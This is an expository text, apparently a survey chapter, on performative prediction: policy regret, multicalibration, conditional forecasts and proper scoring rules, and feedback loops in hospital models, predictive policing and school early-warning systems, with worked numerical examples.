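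Labels from D(φ), the data that any deployed model φ brings about, let the owner estimate Risk(θ, D(φ)) for every other model θ. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, call this performative feedback. It gives the owner more information than the deployed model's loss alone, but it doesn't measure the performative risk of θ, which is Risk(θ, D(θ)). A stable model has the lowest risk on the data it brings about, so if the owner deploys one and compares it with its rivals on recent records set aside for testing, it will have the lowest risk, apart from sampling error.

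Even a randomized trial can mislead. If the site shows a documentary front page to only 1 percent of its visitors, producers have little reason to change what they make, so approval of documentaries stays near 40 percent and clips do better in the trial.

### Policy regret

External regret, which *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* uses to construct stable mixtures, has the same limitation as these tests. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed a different comparison. Let fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) be the loss in round t after a learner has taken the actions x₁ to xₜ, so that the loss can depend on the whole history. Standard regret compares this loss with

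fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y)

for a fixed alternative action y. Here the environment has reacted to what the learner really did, while the learner somehow switches to y unnoticed. Policy regret instead compares the learner with someone who took the action y from the start:

Policy regret = Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min over y of Σ fₜ(y, …, y)

Arora and colleagues point out that a learner can keep its standard regret low without choosing well. If taking some action makes every action equally bad in the next round, a learner who keeps taking it does badly, but its regret stays low because every alternative does just as badly on the same data.

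For a model owner, the action is the deployed model. Under the basic distribution map the data depend only on the current model, so a model φ deployed throughout would have the loss PR(φ) in every round. Policy regret over T rounds is then

Σ PR(θₜ) − T × min over φ of PR(φ)

which Jagadeesan and colleagues call performative regret. An owner who keeps a stable model in place has no external regret, apart from sampling error, but the owner's policy regret grows every round by the gap in performative risk between the stable and the optimal model. For the video site the gap is 10 points of approval a month, and for the biased coin of the previous section it is 0.0042 per flip.

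When the environment's memory is unlimited, no learner can guarantee low policy regret. Arora and colleagues prove this with a simple example. Let y be an action that the learner takes first with some probability p above zero. In the first round, every action has a loss of 0. In each later round, every action has a loss of 1 if the learner's first action was y, and 0 if it wasn't. Over T rounds the learner's expected loss is p(T − 1), while always taking any other action would have given a loss of 0. If there are two actions, we can choose y so that p is at least one half, so the policy regret is at least (T − 1)/2. The standard regret is zero because all actions have the same loss in any given round.

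Fresh feedback can't help in such an environment because it arrives after the only choice that mattered. A company may be in a similar position if its first release permanently loses its users' trust.

The outlook is better if the environment reacts only to the last m actions. Arora and colleagues have the learner hold each action for a batch of τ rounds, with τ larger than m, and treat the average loss over the batch as a single observation. If the underlying algorithm has a standard regret of at most R(J) over J rounds, the policy regret of the batched version is at most

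τ × R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

The middle term accounts for the start of each batch, when the environment is still reacting to the previous action. Suppose R(J) = √J, m = 1, and there are a million rounds. With batches of 100, the bound is 10,000 + 10,000 + 100 = 20,100, or about 0.02 per round.

This means keeping each model in place until people have finished reacting to it, then judging it on the results. It also means trying models that look worse on current data. Arora and colleagues' learner is a bandit algorithm, which receives only the loss of the action it takes and so has to try other actions to learn their losses. The video site would have to promote documentaries for a while, even though its own ratings favor other videos.

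Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) proved in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that low external regret sometimes rules out low policy regret. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. Suppose the opponent always copies the learner's previous move. A learner who always cooperates gets 3 points a round, the best possible long-run average, but has high external regret because defecting would have earned 5 against the same moves. To get low external regret, the learner has to defect in almost every round, which earns about 1 point a round.

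The same paper shows that this conflict disappears when both players use low-regret algorithms that barely change their strategy in response to a few recent moves. But the version of policy regret in that result counts only reactions to the last m moves, and an opponent using such an algorithm hardly reacts in so short a time. The result therefore gives little reassurance about slow responses, such as those of producers who take a year to change what they make.

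### Frozen and fresh feedback compared

Suppose the video site surveyed a small panel before its launch and, by chance, got approval rates of 65 percent for clips and 55 percent for documentaries. It trains a reward model on the answers to predict ratings in place of real raters, and promotes whichever kind the model scores higher. The site can then freeze the reward model or refit it each month to fresh ratings. If producers don't respond to what the site promotes, true approval stays at 50 percent for clips and 60 percent for documentaries. If they do respond, approval follows the earlier table.

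| | Frozen reward model, unresponsive producers | Fresh ratings, unresponsive producers | Fresh ratings, responsive producers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice in month 1 | Clips | Clips | Clips |
| Ratings used after month 1 (clips, documentaries) | None | 50%, 60% | 50%, 40% |
| Choice from month 2 | Clips | Documentaries | Clips |
| Approval from month 2 | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| External regret per month from month 2 | 10 points | 0 | 0 |
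| Policy regret per month from month 2 | 10 points | 0 | 10 points |

The site does equally badly with a frozen reward model and with fresh ratings from responsive producers, but an audit would reveal the problem only with the frozen model. In that case, one month of new ratings would show that viewers prefer documentaries. With responsive producers, an auditor would find that the site predicts approval correctly and promotes the kind that viewers rate higher, no matter how many ratings they collected. Jagadeesan and colleagues note that when the model doesn't affect the data, sampling error is the only uncertainty left after a single deployment.

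If the panel had happened to favour documentaries, the responsive producers would have improved those instead. The site would then have seen 60 percent approval for documentaries against 30 for clips, and kept promoting documentaries. The panel's sampling error therefore determined which of the two the site kept promoting. Fresh feedback normally removes sampling error, but here later ratings corrected the estimate for clips from 65 percent to 50 without changing the choice of clips, so the error had a permanent effect.

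Reducing policy regret wouldn't fix a poor measure of success. If the site measured success by videos watched to the end instead of by approval, clips might score higher under either front page just because they are short. Promoting them would then have no policy regret by that measure.

### Accurate forecasts are always within reach

A stable model may be a poor choice, but it can correctly describe the data it brings about. Perdomo proved in 2025 that a forecaster can achieve this kind of accuracy efficiently, no matter how predictions affect outcomes. In this setting, the prediction p for a person with features x can change that person's outcome y in any way, including sudden jumps, but it can't change the features. The forecaster doesn't know how people respond and sees only the outcomes that follow the predictions it makes.

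The standard of accuracy is multicalibration. It requires that

|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε

for every test c in some chosen collection, where E is the average over people and their outcomes. If c always equals 1, predictions only have to match outcomes on average, which was the standard of the 1954 papers. If c is large only for women with predictions near 70 percent, then about 70 percent of those women must have the predicted outcome. A larger collection of tests makes the standard harder to meet.

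Perdomo's method imagines an opponent who sees each prediction before choosing the outcome. The forecaster predicts for one person at a time, using an algorithm that Vovk and colleagues published in 2005. For each possible prediction p for the next person, the algorithm adds up the past errors:

S(p) = Σ k((x, p), (xᵢ, pᵢ)) × (yᵢ − pᵢ)

The weight k reflects how similarly the tests treat the new case and the old one. If S(p) is positive, predictions in similar cases have tended to be too low. The algorithm predicts 1 if S(1) is zero or positive, and 0 if S(0) is zero or negative. Otherwise S changes sign between 0 and 1, and the algorithm searches for a p at which it is zero. In all three cases

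(y − p) × S(p) ≤ 0

for any outcome y from 0 to 1, so the new error never points in the same direction as the accumulated ones. The total error on each test therefore grows only like √n over n people, and the average error shrinks like 1/√n.

Unlike the 1954 theorem, Perdomo's argument requires continuity only in the weights k, which the forecaster chooses, so it holds even if the public responds abruptly.

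After n people the forecaster has n prediction rules and draws one at random for each new person. With 100 tests and a million people, the theorem guarantees with 95 percent confidence that the error on every test is at most about 0.02, provided the tests take values between −1 and 1 and vary continuously with the prediction. The theorem is a fuller answer to Morgenstern than the 1954 papers were, because it includes a method for finding the forecast. But it doesn't cover traffic, because each driver's journey time depends on what the service predicts for everyone else.

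Multicalibrated predictions are also stable. For squared error, this follows from expanding a square. If h is a rival predictor, then on the data that the forecaster's predictions bring about

E[(y − h)²] − E[(y − p)²] = E[(p − h)²] + 2E[(p − h)(y − p)]

The first term on the right can't be negative. The second is close to zero if the collection includes tests based on p and on h. So no rival in the collection can do noticeably better on these data. Perdomo concludes that algorithms of this kind naturally lead to stability rather than optimality. He also remarks that someone who saw only the resulting data might think the predictor had no influence.

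An example from the same paper shows how poor such predictions can be. Everyone has the same features, and the chance that y = 1 is p + 0.01 if the prediction p is 0.5 or less, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. No single prediction is correct, but a forecaster who chooses at random between 0.5 and a number very slightly above it is right on average. No test that varies continuously with the prediction can find a noticeable error. Yet the squared error is about 0.25, roughly the highest that any prediction can produce. Predicting 0 for everyone, or 1 for everyone, would reduce it to 0.01.

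If y = 1 means graduating from school, 99 percent of students graduate when the forecaster predicts 1, and 1 percent graduate when the forecaster predicts 0. The two forecasts have the same performative risk. Under the multicalibrated forecast, half the students graduate, and the school can't tell from its records that nearly all of them could have graduated if the forecaster had predicted 1.

Other work on calibration sets a limit on error instead of aiming for a match with every test. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to recalibrate a model repeatedly while guaranteeing that its risk stays controlled throughout. This is a useful safeguard against a bad release, but it doesn't show whether a different model would have done better.

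### Forecasts about actions that nobody takes

Suppose a large outbreak will happen unless the government imposes social distancing, which always prevents it, and the government imposes distancing whenever the forecast chance of an outbreak is above one half. Then no forecast of the outbreak is correct. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, suggest forecasting the outcome separately for each action the government might take. The forecast "many infections without distancing, few with it" can be correct, because it affects infections only through the decision about distancing.

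They prove that this condition is also necessary in one sense. If we know only which variables influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the forecast has no influence on the outcome except through the action. When the condition holds, labels for a given action don't depend on the forecast, so a forecaster can learn through ordinary retraining what results from any action people take.

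Labels only cover the actions people take, and a forecaster can exploit this. Suppose, using figures from an example by Boeken and colleagues, that Route A gets drivers to work on time 50 percent of the time and Route B 25 percent, and that everyone takes the route with the better forecast. If the forecaster reports both chances correctly, everyone takes Route A, and the expected squared error is 0.25 because a 50 percent chance is the hardest to predict. If the forecaster instead gives Route A a 20 percent chance, everyone takes Route B, where outcomes are more predictable because drivers are usually late. The expected squared error falls to about 0.19, but drivers arrive on time half as often. The new labels keep confirming the forecast for Route B, and the false forecast for Route A goes untested because nobody takes that route.

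Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so it rewards forecasters for reporting the true probabilities, as long as their forecasts don't affect the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that when forecasts do affect the outcome, forecasters who maximize their expected score generally don't report what they believe. If there are only two possible outcomes and the forecaster's influence is bounded, a specially designed rule can make the best report almost self-consistent, meaning that it nearly matches what the forecaster believes once the report is public. The paper proves that this is impossible with more than two outcomes.

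Boeken and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring each forecast against many outcomes. They score only the error in the probability and leave out the variance of the outcome, which a forecaster can reduce by steering drivers. If the forecast was 25 percent and 30 of 100 drivers on Route B arrive on time, the squared difference is 0.05², or 0.0025. Chance alone would contribute about 0.3 × 0.7/99, or 0.0021, and subtracting that leaves a score of 0.0004.

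Under this score, the forecaster gains nothing by sending drivers to the more predictable route. But the score doesn't penalize the false forecast for Route A as long as nobody drives there. If at least a few drivers took each route, it would penalize errors about both.

### When the test group and the public respond differently

Companies often test a model on some users before releasing it to everyone. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) ask how well a model will work for the wider population when it has already influenced its test group. Their example is a navigation company that tests a routing model in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. In the worst case, the test group reacts in ways that make the predictions come true, while everyone else reacts in ways that make them wrong.

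Retraining on one group can make a forecast less accurate for another. Suppose an app forecasts attendance at a street festival, and 30 percent of people would go if they saw no forecast. The app's test users treat a high forecast as a recommendation, so their attendance is 30 percent plus half the forecast. The rest of the city dislikes crowds, so its attendance is 30 percent minus half the forecast. Retraining on the test users moves the forecast from 30 percent to 45, then 52.5, approaching 60, where it matches their attendance. But when the company shows the rest of the city a forecast of 60 percent, nobody there goes. The original forecast of 30 percent would have led 15 percent of them to go, an error of 15 points instead of 60.

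Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on how bad this can get. In the simplest case only the test group reacts. Let n be the number of people in it, and let m be the most who change in any round. After T fits, the first of them on data from before any deployment, the model's loss on the wider population exceeds the lowest possible by at most

sampling error + K × (1 + r + r² + … + rᵀ⁻²) × (m/n)^(1/a)

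When T = 1, the middle sum is empty, so only the sampling error remains. K is a constant, and a, which is at least 1, depends on how the theory measures the distance between distributions. The number r combines the sensitivity of the data to the model with the sensitivity of the refitted model to the data. If r is above 1, the bound grows exponentially with the number of refits. A larger test group reduces the sampling error, but it removes the other term only if the share of people who react also shrinks to zero.

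Their bounds for a population that also reacts grow similarly. They therefore recommend releasing the first model, fitted before anyone had reacted, and using the later rounds to estimate how many people will respond to it. The usual practice is to release the most recently retrained model. But the estimate assumes that the same share of people react in the test group as in the population, which may be wrong if the test group is made up of volunteers.

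Rodemann and colleagues illustrated the size of these bounds with German labour-market records. Job centres may use predictions of long-term unemployment to decide who gets job training, and effective training makes a prediction of long-term unemployment less likely to come true. In a sample of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had a change in at least one recorded feature within 14 days. For a model refitted to the changed records, the gap between its population loss and its training loss was at most about 0.30, with 95 percent confidence. Sampling error accounted for 0.01 of this bound, and the changed records accounted for the other 0.29.

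A bound of 0.30 is loose, because a model that gives everyone a 50 percent risk has a loss of only 0.69 on the same scale. Rodemann and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration, because a real application would need records of past predictions. People's records can also change within two weeks for reasons unrelated to a model.

One simulation modelled a job centre that trains between 1 and 50 percent of 41,585 people, starting with those at the highest predicted risk, and assumed that everyone trained finds work. The bound on the model's error rose with the share of people trained, so the guarantee became weaker as the centre helped more people, though the actual errors may have grown much less.

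## Decisions that create or hide the labels: medicine, policing and schools

Somebody usually makes a decision between a prediction and its recorded outcome, such as whom to treat, where to patrol or which students to help. That decision can hide a label, as when a bank refuses a loan and never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Statisticians call the labels that remain selective labels. A decision can also alter a label, as when the interest rate a bank sets causes a default. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on performative prediction, lists these as separate kinds of feedback loop. Altered labels are harder to detect because they look the same as any others, whereas the bank knows which labels are missing.

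### A forecast that withholds treatment

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) uses a hypothetical case to show that a model can harm patients and still pass the usual tests after deployment. In this case, a hospital gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone with a certain end-stage cancer. Because of the side effects, it decides to reserve the treatment for the patients likely to live longest, and its researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to it, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients who benefited.

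In a hypothetical example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. With treatment, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survive, and the model predicts exactly these rates. Doctors then treat only patients with a forecast above 50 percent, so patients with fast-growing tumours go untreated and their survival rate falls to 20 percent.

| | Everyone treated | After deployment | After retraining |
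|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors, fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Total deaths | 100 | 120 | 120 |
| Forecast for fast-growing tumours | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Average squared error | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-survivor, counting ties as half. Before deployment, 60 percent of survivors had slow-growing tumours and 60 percent of non-survivors had fast-growing ones. The model therefore ranked 36 percent of pairs correctly and tied on 48 percent, so its AUC was 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60. After deployment, it ranked 50 percent correctly and tied on about 42 percent, which raised the AUC to 0.71.

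Twenty more patients die, but both measures of accuracy improve. Retraining then lowers the forecast for fast-growing tumours to 20 percent. This matches the new records exactly and makes treatment look even less worthwhile, so the retrained model is performatively stable.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general version for a feature with two values, where doctors treated either everyone or no one before the model was deployed. If the treatment helps both groups and doctors then give it only to patients predicted to do well, the AUC can't fall after deployment. In their numerical experiments, the AUC of harmful models sometimes rose by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects.

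Because the treatment changes for only one group, a higher AUC means that the two groups' outcomes have moved further apart. Whether that is good or bad depends on which group changed:

| Whom doctors treat under the model | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good prognosis | No one | Benefit | Harm |
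| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The last row covers much of preventive medicine. Suppose that without a certain drug, 40 of 100 patients in one group and 20 of 100 in another have heart attacks. A model identifies the high-risk group, doctors treat it, and that group's rate falls to 20 percent. The drug has prevented 20 heart attacks, but the model's AUC has dropped from 0.62 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC would withdraw it. If the hospital retrained it instead, the new model would forecast 20 percent for everyone, and if doctors then stopped prescribing the drug, the high-risk group's rate would return to 40 percent.

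A hospital can also check a model's calibration, the match between its forecasts and observed rates. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on the old data stays calibrated after deployment only if it changes nobody's treatment, or changes it only where treatment has no effect. In the radiotherapy example, the hospital would see 20 percent survival against a forecast of 40 percent and could infer that its new policy had changed something. But the heart-attack model is also miscalibrated by 20 points, so the gap doesn't show whether the change was good. Retraining closes the gap in both cases, which removes this evidence of a change.

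They recommend a cluster-randomized trial, in which only some caregivers, chosen at random, have access to the model. In the radiotherapy example, 50 percent of patients would survive without the model and 40 percent with it, so a large enough trial would reveal the harm. By their reading, American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI still focuses on predictive performance.

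The theorem uses no patient data, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But doctors already use forecasts in the way it describes. For instance, the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer is meant to spare patients with poor prospects from treatment that seems futile.

A rule of this kind can also stay in place after the facts that justified it have changed. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of venovenous ECMO, a scarce and risky therapy in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10 percent chance of survival, and one group has an 8 percent chance with the therapy and 5 percent without. If better equipment later raises the group's chance with the therapy to 25 percent, the hospital won't find out, because its new records for this group include only untreated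 patients. The model's forecast for the group will stay near 5 percent however often the hospital retrains it.

### Hospital models retrained on records that their alerts changed

In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated yearly retraining on 31,269 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, in which about 10 percent of the patients died. They trained models on records from 1996 and 1997 and updated them every year until 2019. They assumed that doctors would trust a prediction of death and switch the patient to palliative care, so whenever a model wrongly predicted death, the simulation changed the patient's record from survival to death.

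With the original records, a model updated every year did better than one left frozen since 1997, but the frozen model did better with the altered records.

The AUC did not always reveal the problem. In a test of logistic regression on shuffled data, the AUC held steady over 50 updates while the false positive rate, the share of true survivors whom the model flagged as likely to die, kept rising from its initial 20 percent. The AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, and the ranking hardly changed. But after each update, the simulation reset the alarm threshold to flag 20 percent of the recorded survivors. Because many earlier false alarms were now recorded as deaths, the model flagged more and more patients who would have lived.

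A large stock of clean data gave strong protection. In a test with a different type of model, when the model started with 100 clean records, its false positive rate rose from 5 percent to 25 percent after 40 new ones. When it started with 1,000, the rate was still 5 percent after 440 new ones. Refitting to the past year's data alone was among the worst policies. Earlier researchers had recommended it for this same hospital because it adapts fastest to a new record-keeping system, but that speed also makes it absorb the model's own errors quickly.

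The simulation is a worst case. Among 1,000 patients, a false positive rate of 20 percent means 180 false alarms among the 900 who would otherwise survive. If all 180 of these patients died, deaths would rise from 100 to 280, an increase a hospital would almost certainly notice. When the simulated doctors followed only some of the alarms, the false positive rate rose more slowly.

Hospitals often check a new model with a silent trial, where clinicians don't see its predictions. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* that such a trial can't detect this problem, because hidden predictions don't change anyone's treatment. They also compared two models that altered about the same number of records at the first update. One raised false alarms for 10 percent of survivors, and all of those alarms came true. The other raised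 them for 20 percent, but a random half had no effect. The second model deteriorated much less, probably because its records still included correct outcomes for patients similar to those it had harmed.

Successful alerts alter records in the opposite direction. If a model correctly warns that a patient is dying and doctors save the patient, the record pairs dangerous symptoms with survival. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this with data from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems. In one experiment, alerts averted 5 percent of the deaths the model correctly predicted. After one retraining, the model's AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. With the threshold set to catch 90 percent of deaths, the share of survivors the model correctly left unflagged fell from 44 to 27 percent.

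A model that works can also spoil the training data for another model. When Vaid and colleagues simulated a model that prevented kidney injuries, some of the deaths that would have followed those injuries disappeared from the training data for a separate mortality model. Changing just 18 of 1,074 deaths in this way reduced the share of survivors that the mortality model correctly left unflagged from 63 to 58 percent.

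These declines are surprisingly large for so few changed records, and successful alerts may not account for all of them. The simulation also assumed that staff would neglect 1 percent of the patients whom the model correctly classified as safe, and recorded those patients as deaths. If 10 percent of patients die, this neglect adds almost as many deaths as the successful alerts remove. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, another simulation study, found that effective treatment can sharply lower a model's measured AUC without changing its true predictive performance.

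CHARTwatch has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto about deteriorating patients since October 2020. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, followed up 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians had expected 36 of them, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34, and they were more likely to act when they agreed.

Colacci and colleagues then simulated retraining. In the setting closest to CHARTwatch, an alert had a 10 percent chance of saving a patient who would otherwise have died, twice the rate in Vaid and colleagues' experiment. Even so, they estimated that each retraining would lower the AUC by less than 2 percent, though the losses would accumulate. The result comes from a short poster on one hospital, but it suggests that a single retraining may do much less damage than the earlier simulations implied.

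### Patrols that find crime where they look

Police learn about many offences, such as drug dealing, only when an officer sees them. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) models a police force that sends patrols to places where it has found crime before. In 2020 Adam and colleagues knew of no other work that had analysed a feedback loop numerically.

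Picture an urn of balls, each labelled A or B for one of two neighbourhoods. Each day the force draws a ball, patrols that neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the patrol discovers a crime, the force adds another ball with the same label. Let p be the share of A balls, and let λ_A and λ_B be the chances that a patrol discovers a crime in each neighbourhood. The expected number of balls added per day is

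pλ_A for A and (1 − p)λ_B for B

The ratio of new A balls to new B balls is therefore the urn's current ratio of A to B multiplied by λ_A/λ_B. If λ_A is even slightly higher than λ_B, A's share of the new balls is always higher than its share of the urn, so its share of the urn tends to 100 percent.

Suppose that patrols find crime 60 percent of the time in A and 40 percent of the time in B, and that the urn starts with ten balls of each kind. If patrols were allocated in proportion to these rates, 60 percent would go to A. Ignoring chance variation, the urn model gives A that share after about 70 patrols, but the share keeps rising, to 82 percent after about 2,200 patrols and 91 percent after about 19,000. Every discovery in the records is real, but the number of discoveries depends on where patrols go as well as on crime.

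Patrols can also end up unequal when crime rates are equal, because each area's share settles at a random value that depends heavily on the first few discoveries. With ten balls of each kind at the start, the share has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points around an even split, and later data never correct the difference.

The repair is to weight each discovery by one over the chance that the force would patrol there. A discovery in a neighbourhood with a 20 percent chance of a patrol then counts five times. The expected addition for A becomes

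p × λ_A × (1/p) = λ_A

and the addition for B becomes λ_B, so the urn tends to the ratio of the crime rates whatever its starting point. Ensign and colleagues get the same ratio by discarding some discoveries at random. After a discovery, the force draws a second ball and adds a new one only if the second ball names the other neighbourhood. The expected additions are then p(1 − p)λ_A and p(1 − p)λ_B, and in the example A's share settles at 60 percent.

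This repair assumes that the force knows each neighbourhood's chance of being patrolled and that no neighbourhood's chance is zero. It also assumes that a patrol is equally likely to notice and record the same offence everywhere. If officers record offences in A that they would overlook in B, the corrected urn will reproduce that bias. Finally, the repair assumes that patrols don't change how much crime there is. If a visible patrol deters dealers, the force's records understate the crime that would have occurred without one, and reweighting can't correct for that.

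Crimes that residents report depend less on patrols, so including them weakens the loop. Suppose that for every patrol, residents report an average of 0.6 crimes in A and 0.4 in B, and the force adds a ball for each report as well as for each discovery. A's share then settles at about 65 percent instead of approaching 100. With a tenth as many reports, it settles at about 85 percent. Including reports helps only if people in both neighbourhoods are equally willing to call the police.

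There is little field evidence on whether predictive policing creates a runaway feedback loop. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, used a randomized trial in Los Angeles to compare patrols directed by an algorithm with patrols directed by human analysts. They found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests. Two of the three had helped found the company that sold the algorithm. The trial can't rule out a feedback loop that affects both kinds of patrol, because analysts study past crime records too. It also lasted only months, so it provides little evidence about drift over many years.

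### A cutoff in Wisconsin schools

Wisconsin's dropout early-warning system estimates each student's chance of graduating on time and flags those with a low chance so that schools can help them. If the help works, a flagged student graduates on time, and the warning looks wrong in the records.

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2025) studies nearly a decade of data from the warning system. It estimates the system's effect using a regression discontinuity design, which compares students just below a cutoff with students just above it. The two groups should be almost identical apart from the warning, so a jump in graduation rates at the cutoff would be evidence that the warning had an effect.

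The system ranked students accurately by risk. It may also have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but the researchers couldn't reliably rule out no effect. The estimate is uncertain even with statewide data because only students near the cutoff are informative. If about 80 percent of them graduate, a simple comparison needs about 3,200 students on each side to bring the standard error down to one percentage point. The researchers also argue that a state could target help just as efficiently using students' schools and districts instead of individual scores.

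*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* cites this study as showing empirically that the chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff. The study's own conclusion was more cautious, and the later paper is theoretical, so it adds no evidence that the warnings helped.

Suppose schools help students whose predicted chance of graduating is below 70 percent, and the help raises that chance by 5 percentage points. Students who would have had a 69 percent chance now graduate at a rate of 74 percent, while those with a 71 percent chance get no help and stay at 71. A model refitted to these records would predict that students like the helped group are more likely to graduate, and schools would withdraw help from the next such group. If the state knew that help added 5 points, it could subtract them from the helped students' graduation rate before refitting. The abrupt cutoff can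 prevent retraining from settling, but it also lets researchers estimate this correction. The estimate applies only near the cutoff, and students with a 30 percent chance may gain much more or much less from the same help.

### Recovering hidden and altered labels

A bank can recover hidden labels by making random exceptions to its rule. Suppose it would normally refuse 1,000 applicants but approves 50 of them at random, and 10 of those default. Each approved applicant stands for 20, so the bank can estimate that about 200 of the 1,000 would have defaulted. This estimated default rate of 20% has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points, and the bank bears the losses on the extra loans. The method uses the same reweighting as the repaired urn, and it works because lending to an applicant reveals whether they default.

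Random exceptions aren't enough if the decision alters the outcome and the model doesn't account for it. If doctors treated a random 10 of the 100 patients with fast-growing tumours described earlier, on average 4 of those 10 and 18 of the 90 untreated patients would survive. A model refitted to all 100 records would predict 22 percent survival, and doctors would continue to withhold treatment. The hospital has to record who received treatment and estimate survival separately, which gives 40 percent with treatment and 20 percent without. Ten treated patients are far too few for a reliable comparison. To reduce the standard error of the difference to 4 percentage points, doctors would have to treat about 160 out of 1,600 patients.

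Without such a comparison, the records can't show which deaths the decision caused. If radiotherapy never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived, 60 of the 80 untreated patients who die would have died anyway, and the other 20 die for lack of treatment. All 80 deaths look like correct predictions. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls a forecast "transformative" when it changes the outcome and "operative" when it changes only how the outcome came about.

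Some researchers suggest keeping affected records out of the training data or giving them less weight. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes this for judgements that treatment is futile. In Adam and colleagues' simulations, dropping every new record that the model had flagged worked best. It did almost as well as removing only the altered records, which a real hospital couldn't identify. But on some of the data, dropping flagged records improved the AUC even without a feedback loop, so the benefit may not carry over to other hospitals.

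Dropping records also can't supply missing knowledge. In the radiotherapy example, it would keep the forecast for fast-growing tumours at 40 percent, the correct rate under treatment, but doctors would still withhold the treatment because 40 percent is below their cutoff. In the ECMO example, it would keep the forecast at the old 8 percent and hide the improvement to 25 percent.

A hospital can try to estimate treatment effects from ordinary records, without random exceptions, but it needs to know everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If doctors give radiotherapy to fitter patients and don't record fitness, the treatment will look better than it is. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues warn in *The Risks of Risk Assessment* that even the original training data often include patients who had already received the treatment the model is meant to guide. A low predicted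 risk may then mean that a patient is safe without treatment, or only that similar patients did well because doctors treated them.

Another option is a hold-out set, a group of patients whom doctors treat without seeing the model's scores. Their records show what happens without the model's influence, so the hospital can use them for retraining. But if the model helps patients, those in the hold-out set miss that benefit so that the model can stay accurate for others. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a hospital can justify that. The hospital could instead randomize the model's advice, but Adam and colleagues expect that clinicians would stop trusting a model that gave different advice about two similar patients.

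## Measuring a model's influence and searching for a better model

Retraining finds a model that fits the data produced under the current one. To find a model with a lower performative risk, the owner also has to learn how people would respond to models that haven't been deployed. This takes experiments, assumptions or both, and is worth doing only if the model influences people enough to matter.

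### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a measure of how strongly a firm can influence people. Let z(u) be person u's data as things stand, and let z_f(u) be the data the same person would produce if the firm took action f, such as releasing a new model. The firm's performative power is

P = the largest value, over all permitted actions f, of the average over people u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

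where dist is a chosen measure of distance between data points and E averages over chance.

The measured power depends on the permitted actions. The bank's default rate is 9 percent plus half the rate it predicts, and it has settled on a prediction of 18 percent. If it may predict anything from 0 to 20 percent, its largest effect comes from predicting zero, which lowers the default rate by 9 points, so its power over defaults is at least 0.09. If it may predict up to 100 percent, it could raise the default rate from 18 to 59 percent, so its power is at least 0.41.

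The measured influence also depends on which people and outcomes an investigator chooses. For a video site, these could be how much viewers change what they watch or how much producers change what they make. In a simple market model, Hardt and colleagues find that a monopoly has the most power and that two firms offering perfect substitutes have none. Similarly, two sellers of identical goods have no control over the price.

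Performative power also limits what an owner can gain from steering, which means lowering the loss by moving the data. Let L limit how fast the loss changes with the data. If the owner deploys a new model, people's data move by at most P on average, so the model's loss differs from its loss on the current data by at most LP. On the current data, the retrained model does at least as well as the optimal one. After deployment, the retrained model's loss can be at most LP higher and the optimal model's at most LP lower, so

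PR(retrained model) − PR(optimal model) ≤ 2LP

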